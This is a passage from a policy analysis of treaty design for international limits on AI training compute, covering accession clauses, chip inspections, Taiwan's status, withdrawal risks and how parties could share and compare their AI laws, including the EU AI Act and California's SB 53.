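| Adequate law filed | 60 | 15 | 80% |
| No adequate law filed | 10 | 15 | 40% |
| All parties | 70 | 30 | 70% |

A party with an adequate filing has an 80 per cent chance of complying, compared with an average of 70 per cent. Without one, the chance falls to 40 per cent, a much larger change. The chances differ because parties that break the treaty are less likely to file, which is reasonable to expect of a disorganised or indifferent government. But a government cheating deliberately would probably make sure its file was complete.

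A missing law also matters in itself if a treaty has to restrain private companies. Morland's inspectors cannot close a factory for making a solvent that no law bans. CITES officials have told the parties more than once that enforcement depends on adequate legislation.

Once a government has filed a law, others can ask whether it enforces that law. For example, they can ask how many factories Morland has prosecuted under section 4 of its Solvents Act, and Morland can hardly reply that the treaty's wording is too vague to enforce. A government may still refuse to answer, but its refusal would be public.

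Reviewing laws also takes little time or money. In little more than a year, CITES officials reviewed laws or gave legal advice 64 times, for 43 parties and one territory. They commented on Oman's draft regulations the day after receiving them. The convention's whole work programme, of which this is a small part, has a budget of about $6.6 million for 2026. By contrast, FATF and its partners took more than eight years to assess 120 countries and still had 85 left.

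### When inspection is needed

Sharing laws may be enough if the likely lawbreakers are private parties, the government gains little by protecting them, and outsiders can detect a breach. White phosphorus matches came close to meeting these conditions. A foreign chemist could buy a box and test it, and no government needed the matches for its defence. The main risk was that a government would tolerate a few illegal factories to protect jobs, but their matches would eventually have turned up in shops.

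Money laundering and wildlife smuggling are harder to detect, and officials sometimes take bribes to overlook them. The parties therefore need evidence of how officials enforce the law, such as figures on seizures and prosecutions, and occasional visits to check those figures. FATF's grades suggest that without this evidence, the parties would often overestimate each other's enforcement.

Inspection becomes necessary if the state has a strong motive to break the rule and can hide the breach, especially if one hidden breach could do great harm. Weapons programmes are the clearest example, and secret work on government-owned AI chips could pose the same problem. Inspectors need access to state facilities as well as private ones, because in the Soviet case the state was running the forbidden programme. They also need the right to visit sites the government has not declared.

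Inspectors can still learn from a filed law whether they could enter a private factory without the owner's consent and whether a manager who destroyed records would face a penalty. The parties could also send inspectors first to countries whose laws are weak or missing. They should still visit some countries with excellent laws, chosen unpredictably. Otherwise, a government that planned to cheat would have one more reason to write a good law.

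## How states could join an agreement on AI compute

The main reason to build an agreement around AI compute is that a government that wanted to train a forbidden AI system in secret would need thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies make. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can track software, which can cross a border in seconds.

The supply chain for AI chips is narrow, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work on AI far more capable than people. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most of the chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all of them in a couple of plants, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that etch the finest circuits. Two Korean companies and one American company dominate the market for the memory the chips need.

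Training runs can also be measured by counting the arithmetic steps involved, called floating-point operations (FLOP). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) measures computing power against Nvidia's H100 chip, which can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. A thousand could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a fortnight. An inspector who knows how many chips a site holds can therefore estimate the largest run it could complete.

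### Where diplomacy stands

No treaty yet limits AI compute, and China and the United States, the two governments whose agreement would matter most, have only begun to discuss AI. China's commerce ministry said the two held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026 (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). According to the Chinese account in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed in Washington later that month to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next round due in November.

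In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

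The US and China are still opponents on chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

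The two governments may also disagree about who else should take part. China wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A treaty negotiated at the UN would probably be open to every state from the start, while one that came out of the bilateral talks would need a rule for admitting other states.

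### Invitation to the Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no limit on compute. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council members, before it takes effect. It was not yet in force in January 2025.

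According to a Council of Europe guide (2025), the organisation's members can sign and ratify the convention, as can the European Union and eleven outside states that helped negotiate it, including the United States, Japan, Canada and Israel. Any other state needs an invitation under Article 31, which is possible only once the convention is in force.

A government that wants an invitation to join the convention normally sends a letter signed by its foreign minister. The organisation's staff then consult every member state, including those that have not joined the convention. The Committee of Ministers, where the member governments are represented, can issue the invitation only if all the parties to the convention consent. The invitation lapses after five years. The convention binds the state three to four months after it deposits its instrument of accession, and the state must help pay for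 monitoring.

A veto over new members is easier to defend in a convention about shared political values than in one about chips. China and South Korea both need an invitation to join under Article 31. If a compute agreement copied that article, a single party could keep out a country whose chip factories the others needed to inspect.

### The MIRI drafts

MIRI's researchers have published two versions of a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the second is a later revision by Scher and colleagues. Both would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require governments to report runs above 10²² FLOP in advance, and place every chip cluster more powerful than sixteen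 H100s under international monitoring.

Both versions severely restrict states outside the treaty. Under Article I, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Article VI of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft creates a presumption against selling AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to non-parties. Even ordinary processors need authorisation if made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, which would include chips for phones and many cars.

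Yet the book's version has no clause on signature, accession or entry into force. Article III of the later version defines the coalition as the parties to the agreement but gives no procedure for becoming a party. Unless the negotiators had agreed otherwise, the general law of treaties would then let each member veto new members, even though the coalition hopes to include the whole world. The treaty would also not take effect until all the states that negotiated it had consented. A similar condition defeated the first attempt to ban white phosphorus matches.

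The deadlines are also a problem for states that join late. Article V of the book's version gives each party 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find its large clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of them. Read literally, the article sets a deadline that would already have passed for a state joining three years later. The drafters could fix this by counting the 120 days from the date the treaty enters into force for each party.

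A newcomer's influence would differ greatly between the versions. The earlier one gives every party a vote in an annual conference and a chance to be elected to a fifteen-member council. The permanent members of the UN Security Council hold five of the council's seats. In the later version, the council initially consists of the United States and China, and each has a veto. The council can admit more members. Other parties can suggest amendments, but only the council can adopt them.

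The later version also has a six-stage plan for reaching an agreement, which it presents as a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations, then set up secure communication channels and exchange confidential information about their most important AI systems. Other countries could start disclosing their data centres in a standard format before any country accepted a limit on training. The incident channel agreed in September would fit into the second stage.

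### Proposals without a finished entry rule

Some other proposals focus on members' obligations. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023) would ban the development of AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. It leaves the creation of an enforcement agency to further negotiations. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten propose a conditional treaty, under which developers could exceed a compute threshold only with rigorous oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes would supervise audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A state that joined would presumably need its own institute or an arrangement to use another country's.

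*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify jurisdictions whose oversight of AI met international standards, rather than approving each company or model. Participating states could refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified jurisdictions and stop exporting specialised chips to those jurisdictions. Like the Financial Action Task Force, the organisation would need to assess how well a state's laws work in practice as well as what they say.

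| Text | How an outside state gets in | What it loses by staying out |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | By invitation, after all parties consent | Nothing under the rules on joining |
| *If Anyone Builds It* draft | No procedure, so by default all parties must consent | AI chips, chip-making equipment and freely traded advanced processors |
| Scher and colleagues | No procedure in the article on membership | The right to own or operate the AI chips the agreement covers |
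| Trager and colleagues | The organisation certifies its oversight | Possibly chips, and export markets for goods that depend on AI |

### A clause for two founding states

Suppose that the United States and China conclude an agreement with MIRI's thresholds and want other states to join. They could write an accession clause with five parts:

1. Any state may accede by depositing an instrument with the depositary, and no party votes on it.
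2. From the day of deposit, the state must prevent training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.
3. Within 60 days, the state declares every cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s, giving its location, the number and type of chips, the owner and the main users.
4. Within another 60 days, inspectors from the treaty's technical body visit the state and check the declaration.
5. Once the inspectors confirm it, the parties may sell the state AI chips. If they fail to come in time, the state may buy a limited number until they do.

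The founders would probably not trust each other as depositary, so they could appoint a third government, such as Switzerland, or the head of the technical body. The deadline at the end of the clause makes accession fairer, because without it a founder could keep a competitor waiting for chips by never sending inspectors. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft similarly treats a training run as approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, but it lets the agency extend that period as often as it likes. An accession clause should allow one extension at most.

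Morland, the imaginary state that joined the solvent treaty, shows how the clause would work. It has 3,000 AI chips in four data centres and wants to buy more.

| Date | Event | Staged clause | Entry by notice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2028 | Morland deposits its instrument | It must stop large training runs but cannot yet buy chips | It must stop large training runs and can buy chips |
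| 30 April | The declaration is due | Morland lists its clusters | Morland may not have declared anything |
| 29 June | The inspection is due | Inspectors check the four sites | Nobody has visited |
| 30 June | The inspectors confirm the declaration | Morland can buy chips | No change |

Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors compare the declaration with manufacturers' and distributors' sales records from the previous few years. If these showed that Morland's companies had bought 3,400 chips, the government would have to account for the 400 missing from the declaration, which might have broken, gone abroad or ended up in a fifth data centre. Smuggled chips would not appear in the sales records, so finding them would take other evidence, such as unusual electricity use, information from other governments' intelligence services or a report from someone who worked at the site.

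If Morland could join by notice alone, it would get its chips four months sooner and the technical body would save the cost of a visit. But an insincere government could sign an instrument and order 50,000 chips the same day. If inspectors arrived a year later and found a hidden cluster, the parties would already have supplied the chips to enlarge it.

A state that has no large clusters and does not want any would need only to give notice and submit a one-page declaration. Sending inspectors to every such country would take them away from places with thousands of chips.

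The founders would also have more influence over outsiders than the parties did in the example of ten equal trading states, where a trade restriction attracted nobody until seven had joined. MIRI argues that no outside country could realistically make the most advanced AI hardware if the United States, China and their close allies acted together. But the founders would need Taiwan, which has the most important factories, and the Netherlands, which supplies the machines for them, to be among the first to take part.

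### Taiwan

Few governments recognise Taiwan as a state, and China claims it as part of its own territory. If the clause admitted "any state", the depositary would have to decide whether Taiwan qualified, and China might leave the agreement if the answer was yes. But if Taiwan stayed outside, Article I of either MIRI draft would deny it the right to operate the chip factories that the other parties depended on and that most needed monitoring. Article VI of the book's version would also presumptively bar ASML from selling it new machines.

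Scher and colleagues cite nuclear inspections in Taiwan as a precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an arrangement that also involves the United States, and Taiwan considers itself bound by the principles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The government in Taipei signed that treaty in 1968 and ratified it through Washington in January 1970, the year before it lost China's seat at the United Nations, although Scher and colleagues treat Taiwan as never having signed. Most governments stopped counting Taiwan as a party. The precedent is useful because inspections continued despite the disagreement about Taiwan's status.

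A compute agreement could do the same through a separate article. The technical body would conclude an inspection agreement with the authorities that control the factories, and the article would state that this implied nothing about the authorities' legal status. As long as inspections continued, the parties would apply the rules on chips and equipment to those factories as if they were in a member state.

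Full membership under a neutral name, as in the World Trade Organization, would give Taiwan a vote as well. China accepted that arrangement for trade, but Taiwan joined only after China had. Beijing might be less willing to accept it in a security agreement. Alternatively, China's own accession could cover the island, much as colonial powers once sent notices for their territories under the match treaty. Taiwan would certainly reject this, and Chinese officials could not open its factories to inspectors anyway.

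### A state that joins for chips and then leaves

A state that left the agreement, as North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, could break the limit on training within days. Ten thousand H100s running at half speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two and a half days.

Both MIRI drafts require twelve months' notice of withdrawal. During that year, the departing state must hand over its large clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. If it later works towards superintelligence, it remains subject to what the drafts call protective actions, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond those in most earlier treaties and that sanctions did not stop North Korea.

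The weak point is that a government about to break its promise must help disarm itself. If it expelled the inspectors on the day it gave notice, the remaining parties would have to choose between sanctions, which might take years to work, and force. The researchers mention technical alternatives, such as chips that stop working unless several parties keep renewing a licence. They also suggest that the United States and China could each hold a switch that permanently disables the other's clusters. Governments would hesitate to install such a switch in equipment their hospitals or armed forces relied on, and engineers would have to show that the owner could not remove it.

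A simpler protection is to give a newcomer access to compute in stages. For its first two years, it could rent computing time in clusters on the founders' territory, and the founders could cut off its access in minutes. It would then receive physical chips in batches, each after a satisfactory inspection. The newcomer would depend on its suppliers for a while, and some governments would refuse for that reason. Staged access also wouldn't protect against a founder leaving. The United States and China would start with most of the chips, so no accession clause could keep them in the agreement.

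### A host for other countries' data centres

A small country with cheap electricity might own no large clusters when it joins, so its declaration would be blank and its first inspection would be short. It could then import chips and rent them to companies from states outside the agreement.

The US government already worries about China's use of AI chips rented abroad. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that these could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). The American rule of 16 November requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that will give companies from China and 21 other countries access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) adds that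 exporters need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. Data centres must also find out who ultimately owns their customers.

The accession clause therefore has to track customers as well as chips. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft requires a new register of clusters every 90 days, with the location and serial numbers of the chips, and allows inspectors to monitor how operators use them. The register does not have to include customers' nationality, but adding it would let the technical body notice if most of a country's new capacity was serving a single outside state. The clause could also require a new inspection before a host's capacity passed 750 H100s and again at higher levels, so that the host could not rely indefinitely on an easy first inspection.

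Host countries have reasons to want such an agreement. Under the American rule, the United States alone decides which countries present too high a risk. A treaty could give Malaysia or Brazil known conditions for access and somewhere to appeal. MIRI expects poorer countries to hesitate over the cost of monitoring and suggests that richer parties share that cost.

### A rival offered lesser status

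France, India or Russia might accept a limit on AI training but refuse to let two other governments administer it. Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing any training run above 10²² FLOP in any member state. A French company might reasonably fear that its American competitors would learn its methods or that an inspector would delay its work. Scher and colleagues expect powerful states to join only if it suits their security and economic interests, and they leave the council's final membership to negotiation.

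India has stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than fifty years, which shows the risk of permanently dividing members into privileged and ordinary ones. A seat that states could earn, like a vote under the Antarctic Treaty, would be easier to accept. Three years of accurate declarations and unobstructed inspections would be a better test than the number of chips a state has, because a test based on chips would lead governments to buy as many as possible before joining. Having an independent panel decide would stop a founder from blocking a qualified rival.

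China could be in the same position if the United States and its allies founded the agreement without it and offered it chips but no veto. That offer might not attract China. Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own supply. He thought its industry was probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. As an American official defending export controls, he had reason to stress China's weakness. But if China will use worse chips to avoid depending on the United States, it is unlikely to join a treaty without a veto just to get better ones.

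### Whether denying chips is coercion

A country without access to AI chips could fall behind in medicine, industry and defence. If the only way to get them is to accept foreign inspectors and rules it did not write, its consent may look more like submission. This objection is stronger against the MIRI drafts because they also restrict many ordinary processors and raise the possibility of military action against countries outside the agreement.

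The law treats trade pressure and force differently. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state procured it by threatening or using force in breach of the UN Charter. The conference that adopted the Convention condemned economic coercion in a separate declaration but did not add it to the article. Refusing to sell chips would therefore probably not invalidate an accession, although it might lead to disputes under trade agreements. An accession obtained by threatening to bomb a data centre could well be void. The parties could promise not to treat such attacks on each other as aggression, but this would not take away an outside state's rights under the Charter.

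MIRI replies that one uncontrolled superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, so no state can claim a private right to build it. It compares the restrictions with the sanctions on North Korea's nuclear programme. It also wants to attract members by offering access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, and technical help for poorer countries. A government will probably accept most of this argument if it accepts the premise about extinction, but if it doubts that premise, it will see the agreement as two rich countries protecting their lead.

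A well-designed accession clause could narrow this disagreement even if the parties never agreed about the risk. Outside states would have less reason to object if any state could join without a vote, the founders accepted the same inspections, and someone other than a competitor decided when a state qualified for chips. The drafters could also copy the Montreal Protocol's exception for outside states that comply with its controls. A state that objected to membership on principle could then keep its supply of chips by opening its clusters to inspection. Countries under American export controls currently have no comparable procedure for regaining access to chips.

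### A five-year delay

The match treaty gave latecomers five years before it bound them. A match factory in 1914 worked much as it had in 1909, so the delay only prolonged the same harm. AI changes much faster. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed to reach a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a system that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take 10²⁴/3ᵗ after *t* years.

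| Delay before the treaty binds a newcomer | FLOP needed for the same capability |
|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ |
| 120 days | 7.0 × 10²³ |
| One year | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| Five years | 4.1 × 10²¹ |

After five years, the run would be 243 times smaller. It would fall below 10²² FLOP, the level at which MIRI's drafts require a report, and sixteen H100s could finish it in three days instead of two years. A newcomer with a five-year exemption could also train systems far above the ban's threshold, and companies from member states would have a strong reason to move there.

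The estimate describes a past trend in language models, and the agreement's own limits on research might slow that trend. If the yearly improvement fell from a factor of 3 to 1.5, the five-year reduction would be about 8-fold instead of 243-fold. But a single invention can exceed the average yearly improvement. The same study attributed a sevenfold reduction to the transformer, the design behind current language models.

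Newcomers would still need time, since a government cannot find and register every cluster in a day. The drafters could set a different starting date for each duty. The ban on large training runs would begin on the day of deposit, because a government can order a company to stop a run immediately. Newcomers could have 120 days from accession to move their chips into monitored buildings, the same period the founders gave themselves. A newcomer would have little reason to use all 120 days, because it could not buy chips until inspectors had confirmed its declaration.

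## How parties could share their AI laws

A state that accedes to a compute agreement needs legal power to stop a company's training run, and the other parties will want to read the law that provides it. Few governments have such a law. Governments that have legislated on advanced AI mostly require companies to test their models and report problems, and they count computation in different ways.

### The laws in December 2026

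The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed of these laws. It has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, and adds duties for models that carry "systemic risk". Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the compute threshold for general-purpose models.

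In the United States, the most specific rules come from individual states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Illinois has also passed a frontier-AI law.

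China has no single AI statute and regulates AI mainly through binding administrative measures on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI services and the labelling of AI-generated content. The 2023 generative AI measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public. None of these measures limits how much compute a company may use for training.

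Many other countries have a strategy or a bill but no statute. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) counted about 13 African countries with AI strategies or draft policies in July 2025. They also described bills pending in Nigeria and Kenya. By the following summer, Kenya had a new AI bill, so their description of the Kenyan bill was out of date.

### Twenty jurisdictions, mapped by hand

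Researchers currently have to find the texts of AI laws themselves. For *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) did this for the EU and 19 countries and territories, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. They define a middle power as a jurisdiction that has influence over AI but hosts no developer of the most advanced models, which excludes the United States and China.

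Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They used the same list of search terms everywhere and looked for four kinds of rule:

- duties to assess large-scale risks
- duties to test models or check claims about them
- prohibitions, and arrangements for detecting breaches
- duties to report serious incidents

They copied each relevant provision word for word and recorded who had to do what, and with what legal force. If a completed search found nothing, they recorded a "confirmed absence". This is more useful than a blank entry, which could mean that a country has no rule or that nobody looked. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction.

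The search produced 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, or about five per jurisdiction. Only 22 per cent of their provisions were in binding law. Japan and Kenya had provisions in all four areas, but none in binding law. South Africa, which withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026, had nothing that qualified. Only the EU had a binding duty in force for model providers to report serious incidents.

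Some AI rules were outside AI statutes. South Korea has a binding AI statute, but the only incident-reporting duty the researchers found there was in voluntary guidelines for banks and other financial companies. A treaty clause that required parties to share only their "AI laws" could easily miss it.

The mapping has limits that filings by governments could partly overcome. The researchers lacked a fluent reader for texts in Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean, so they used AI translation, translated the results back to check them, and asked experts to settle differences. They left out defence and national security, and they expect their findings to be out of date within months. The paper, a working draft, also describes Korean law inconsistently, which the Korean government could clear up with a short statement. The abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty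 on model developers to evaluate their models, but a later chapter lists an article of the Korean statute among the binding evaluation provisions that reach developers.

Independent research would still be needed alongside a government's own filing, because officials have little reason to volunteer that a rule is unenforceable or does not apply to anyone who builds AI models. Schwab and colleagues could judge this because they asked the same questions about every jurisdiction.

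### Channels that already carry some AI laws

Governments already have several ways to tell each other about AI rules, and some are compulsory. None would give the parties to a compute agreement a full set of the texts.

The Council of Europe convention on AI comes closest in subject. Article 24 requires each party to report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the convention to public authorities and private companies. The conference of the parties decides the format, so it could ask for legal texts, but the article does not require them. The wait for a first report is also long, since a state that became a party on 1 January 2027 could send its report as late as the end of 2028.

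Article 3 of the convention requires a state to declare, when it signs or deposits its instrument, whether it will apply the convention's principles to private companies directly or take other measures. An acceding state therefore has to explain part of its legal approach when it joins, much as states joining the 1910 trafficking convention had to enclose their laws. But this declaration of intent can be a single sentence. The convention also excludes national defence, lets parties leave out activities that protect their national security, and mostly does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use. A secret military training run could fall under all three exclusions.

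The EU notified the WTO of its draft AI Act in 2021, under the duty to give notice of draft product rules. Legislators later added a chapter on general-purpose models, so a government that read only the original notice would not have learned of the compute threshold. The WTO's agreement on services also requires members to report, at least once a year, new laws that significantly affect trade in services they have agreed to open. A limit on how a company trains a model inside its own data centre may fall under neither duty, because it does not regulate a product's characteristics and may not regulate a service sold abroad.

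In 2024, Italy used the EU's notification system for technical rules to share the AI bill it adopted the following year. The system does not cover the EU's own laws, and it generally exempts national rules that only carry out binding EU law. The AI Act fills part of this gap. Under Article 99, member states must notify the European Commission of their rules on penalties and of any later changes to them.

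The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, runs a policy database with profiles of 89 states. No treaty requires states to take part. Schwab and colleagues, who used the database as a starting point, write that such databases often list instruments and their status, but not which duties the instruments impose or on whom.

| Channel | Binding | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, Article 24 | On its parties, once in force | Legal texts, unless the conference asks for them; defence |
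| WTO notices of product rules | On WTO members | Rules with little effect on trade, and probably most limits on training |
| WTO notices on services | On WTO members | Laws outside the services a member has agreed to open |
| EU notification system | On EU member states | The EU's own laws, and most national rules that carry them out |
| OECD database | No | Often, the duties themselves and who bears them |

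The technical body in a compute agreement could still collect whatever these channels contain. With a link to the EU's official text, for example, the Commission would not need to send the Act again.

### Penalties that no other party has to see

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires governments to legislate but does not require them to share their laws. Under Article IX, each party must create or empower an agency to penalise people and organisations that carry out restricted research, and must pass or amend statutes where necessary. The penalties must be proportionate and strong enough to deter. Restricted research includes work on much more efficient training methods and on better AI chips.

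This duty to enact penalties does not extend to the agreement's other bans. Most governments would need a law to enforce Article IV's limit on training runs, but the article sets no standard for the punishment. A state could make secret research a serious crime but fine a company only a trivial sum for an enormous training run. The other parties might object that so small a fine does not prevent such runs, but they could not cite an article on the size of the penalty.

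None of the draft's fifteen articles requires parties to send each other their AI laws. Parties must give the technical body much other information, including the code and data for monitored training runs and the serial numbers of chips in large clusters. The technical body would therefore have a list of a country's chips but might not have the country's law against hiding them. A party could ask for a statute under Article XI, which lets it demand an explanation from another party within five days, but only if it already had a concern about that party.

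The omission is probably easy to correct. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues cite the American statute that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for controlling private industry. The convention also requires its parties to report their legal measures, and that requirement could be the model for the missing article.

### A clause and a one-page form

The accession clause for the United States and China could be followed by a law-sharing clause:

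1. Each party sends the technical body every law, regulation and general written instruction that limits AI training, controls AI chips or requires reports about either. This includes rules made by states, provinces and regulators of particular industries.
2. A state that accedes sends these texts with its instrument. If it has no suitable law yet, it sends the order by which it will stop banned training runs in the meantime, and files its implementing law within 120 days.
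3. Each party reports a new law, amendment, repeal or expiry within seven days.
4. Every text comes with a one-page form in English and Chinese. If the two differ, the original text prevails.
5. A party may withhold a text to protect national security, but it must give the text's date, its general subject and the authority that issued it. No withheld text may permit anything the agreement bans.
6. The technical body publishes the filings and a list of parties that are late.
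7. Each January, every party confirms that its file is complete or corrects it.

With a yearly confirmation, no one can mistake silence for an unchanged law, as they can with the WTO's intellectual property filings. Confirming should take an official a few minutes if the file is up to date. The order in the second paragraph matters because the ban on large training runs starts on the day of deposit. Otherwise, Morland could accede and then have no power to stop a company that was already training.

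The form would let a reader compare laws without studying each one from beginning to end. Here it is for the EU and California.

| Line | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Legal text | AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, as amended | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) |
| Authority | European Commission, through its AI Office | Office of Emergency Services for incident reports; Attorney General for penalties |
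| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁵ floating-point operations creates a presumption of systemic risk | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations makes a model a "frontier model" |
| How it is counted | All computation used for training, including the generation of synthetic data and fine-tuning before release | The original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications |
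| Reporting duties | Notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it; report serious incidents "without undue delay" | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Penalties | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation, for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
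| Exemptions for defence | AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | No general exemption, but "catastrophic risk" excludes lawful activity of the federal government |
| Date of last change | July 2026 | Signed September 2025, in force January 2026 |

The form alone shows two weaknesses in these laws. The EU's duty to report incidents involving these models has no fixed deadline, so a provider and the Commission could disagree about whether a report was late. In California, a developer with revenue of $400 million has to report incidents but does not face the Act's civil penalty for failing to.

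Neither law bans a training run because of its size, so the EU and the United States would need new legislation if they joined an agreement with a 10²⁴ limit. The technical body should add a line to the form where parties name the provision that enacts the ban. Most of the other jurisdictions in the mapping would write "none" under compute threshold, since the researchers found one only in the EU and South Korea.

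### One training run under three sets of rules

A company plans to train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It has 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which it can run at half their maximum speed, or a combined 4.9 × 10¹⁸ or so operations a second. If it starts at midnight on 1 January 2027, it will finish on 28 April.

| Computation | Time from start | Rule at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 34 minutes | Draft agreement: runs above this need reporting and approval before they start |
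| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.3 days | Draft agreement: runs above this are banned |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 23 days | EU: models above this are presumed to carry systemic risk |
| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 117 days | The planned run ends |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 234 days | California: models above this are frontier models |

Training the finished model took five times the EU's compute threshold. The company may complete the run, but to offer the model in the EU it must notify the Commission and meet the extra duties. It can argue that the model does not carry systemic risk, because the threshold creates only a presumption. The duties do not depend on where the model was trained. A company in Texas would have the same duties if it offered the model in the EU, and none under this chapter if it did not.

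In California, the same model is at half the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the frontier-AI law does not apply. It would apply if the company later used more than another 5 × 10²⁵ operations to improve the model, because later modifications count towards the total. A developer that intends from the start to exceed the threshold is covered as soon as it begins training.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the run is fifty times larger than the limit, so the company may not begin it. The technical body could allow an exception for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, but either the United States or China could veto the exception.

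The ban and the two thresholds have different purposes, so the gap between them does not mean that one of the numbers is wrong. Legislators in Brussels and Sacramento wanted to identify the models that deserve closer attention. The draft's ban is meant to stop development well before it becomes dangerous, and its limit is set low enough to leave a margin for better algorithms.

### Why the counting rule needs its own line

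Small differences in counting can decide whether a law applies to a run near a threshold, but a run of 5 × 10²⁵ is far enough from each threshold that they do not matter.

Developers often use one model to generate training data for another, which takes a lot of computation. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts the computation used to generate this synthetic data towards the new model's total. California's definition lists the training run and later modifications but does not mention synthetic data. A developer that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations for training and 2 × 10²⁵ to generate the data could therefore argue that it was under California's threshold of 10²⁶, although the two together come to 1.1 × 10²⁶.

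The type of arithmetic also affects the count. Chips can work with whole numbers (integers) or floating-point numbers, and can store either with more or fewer bits. California counts both integer and floating-point operations, while the EU's text refers only to floating-point ones. Under Article II of the draft agreement, the total is the number of operations in the format used or the equivalent in a 16-bit format, whichever is higher. If the equivalent depends on the number of bits, as it does in the draft's measure of chip performance, 6 × 10²³ operations with 32-bit numbers would count as 1.2 × 10²⁴, making the run illegal even though the raw count is well under the limit.

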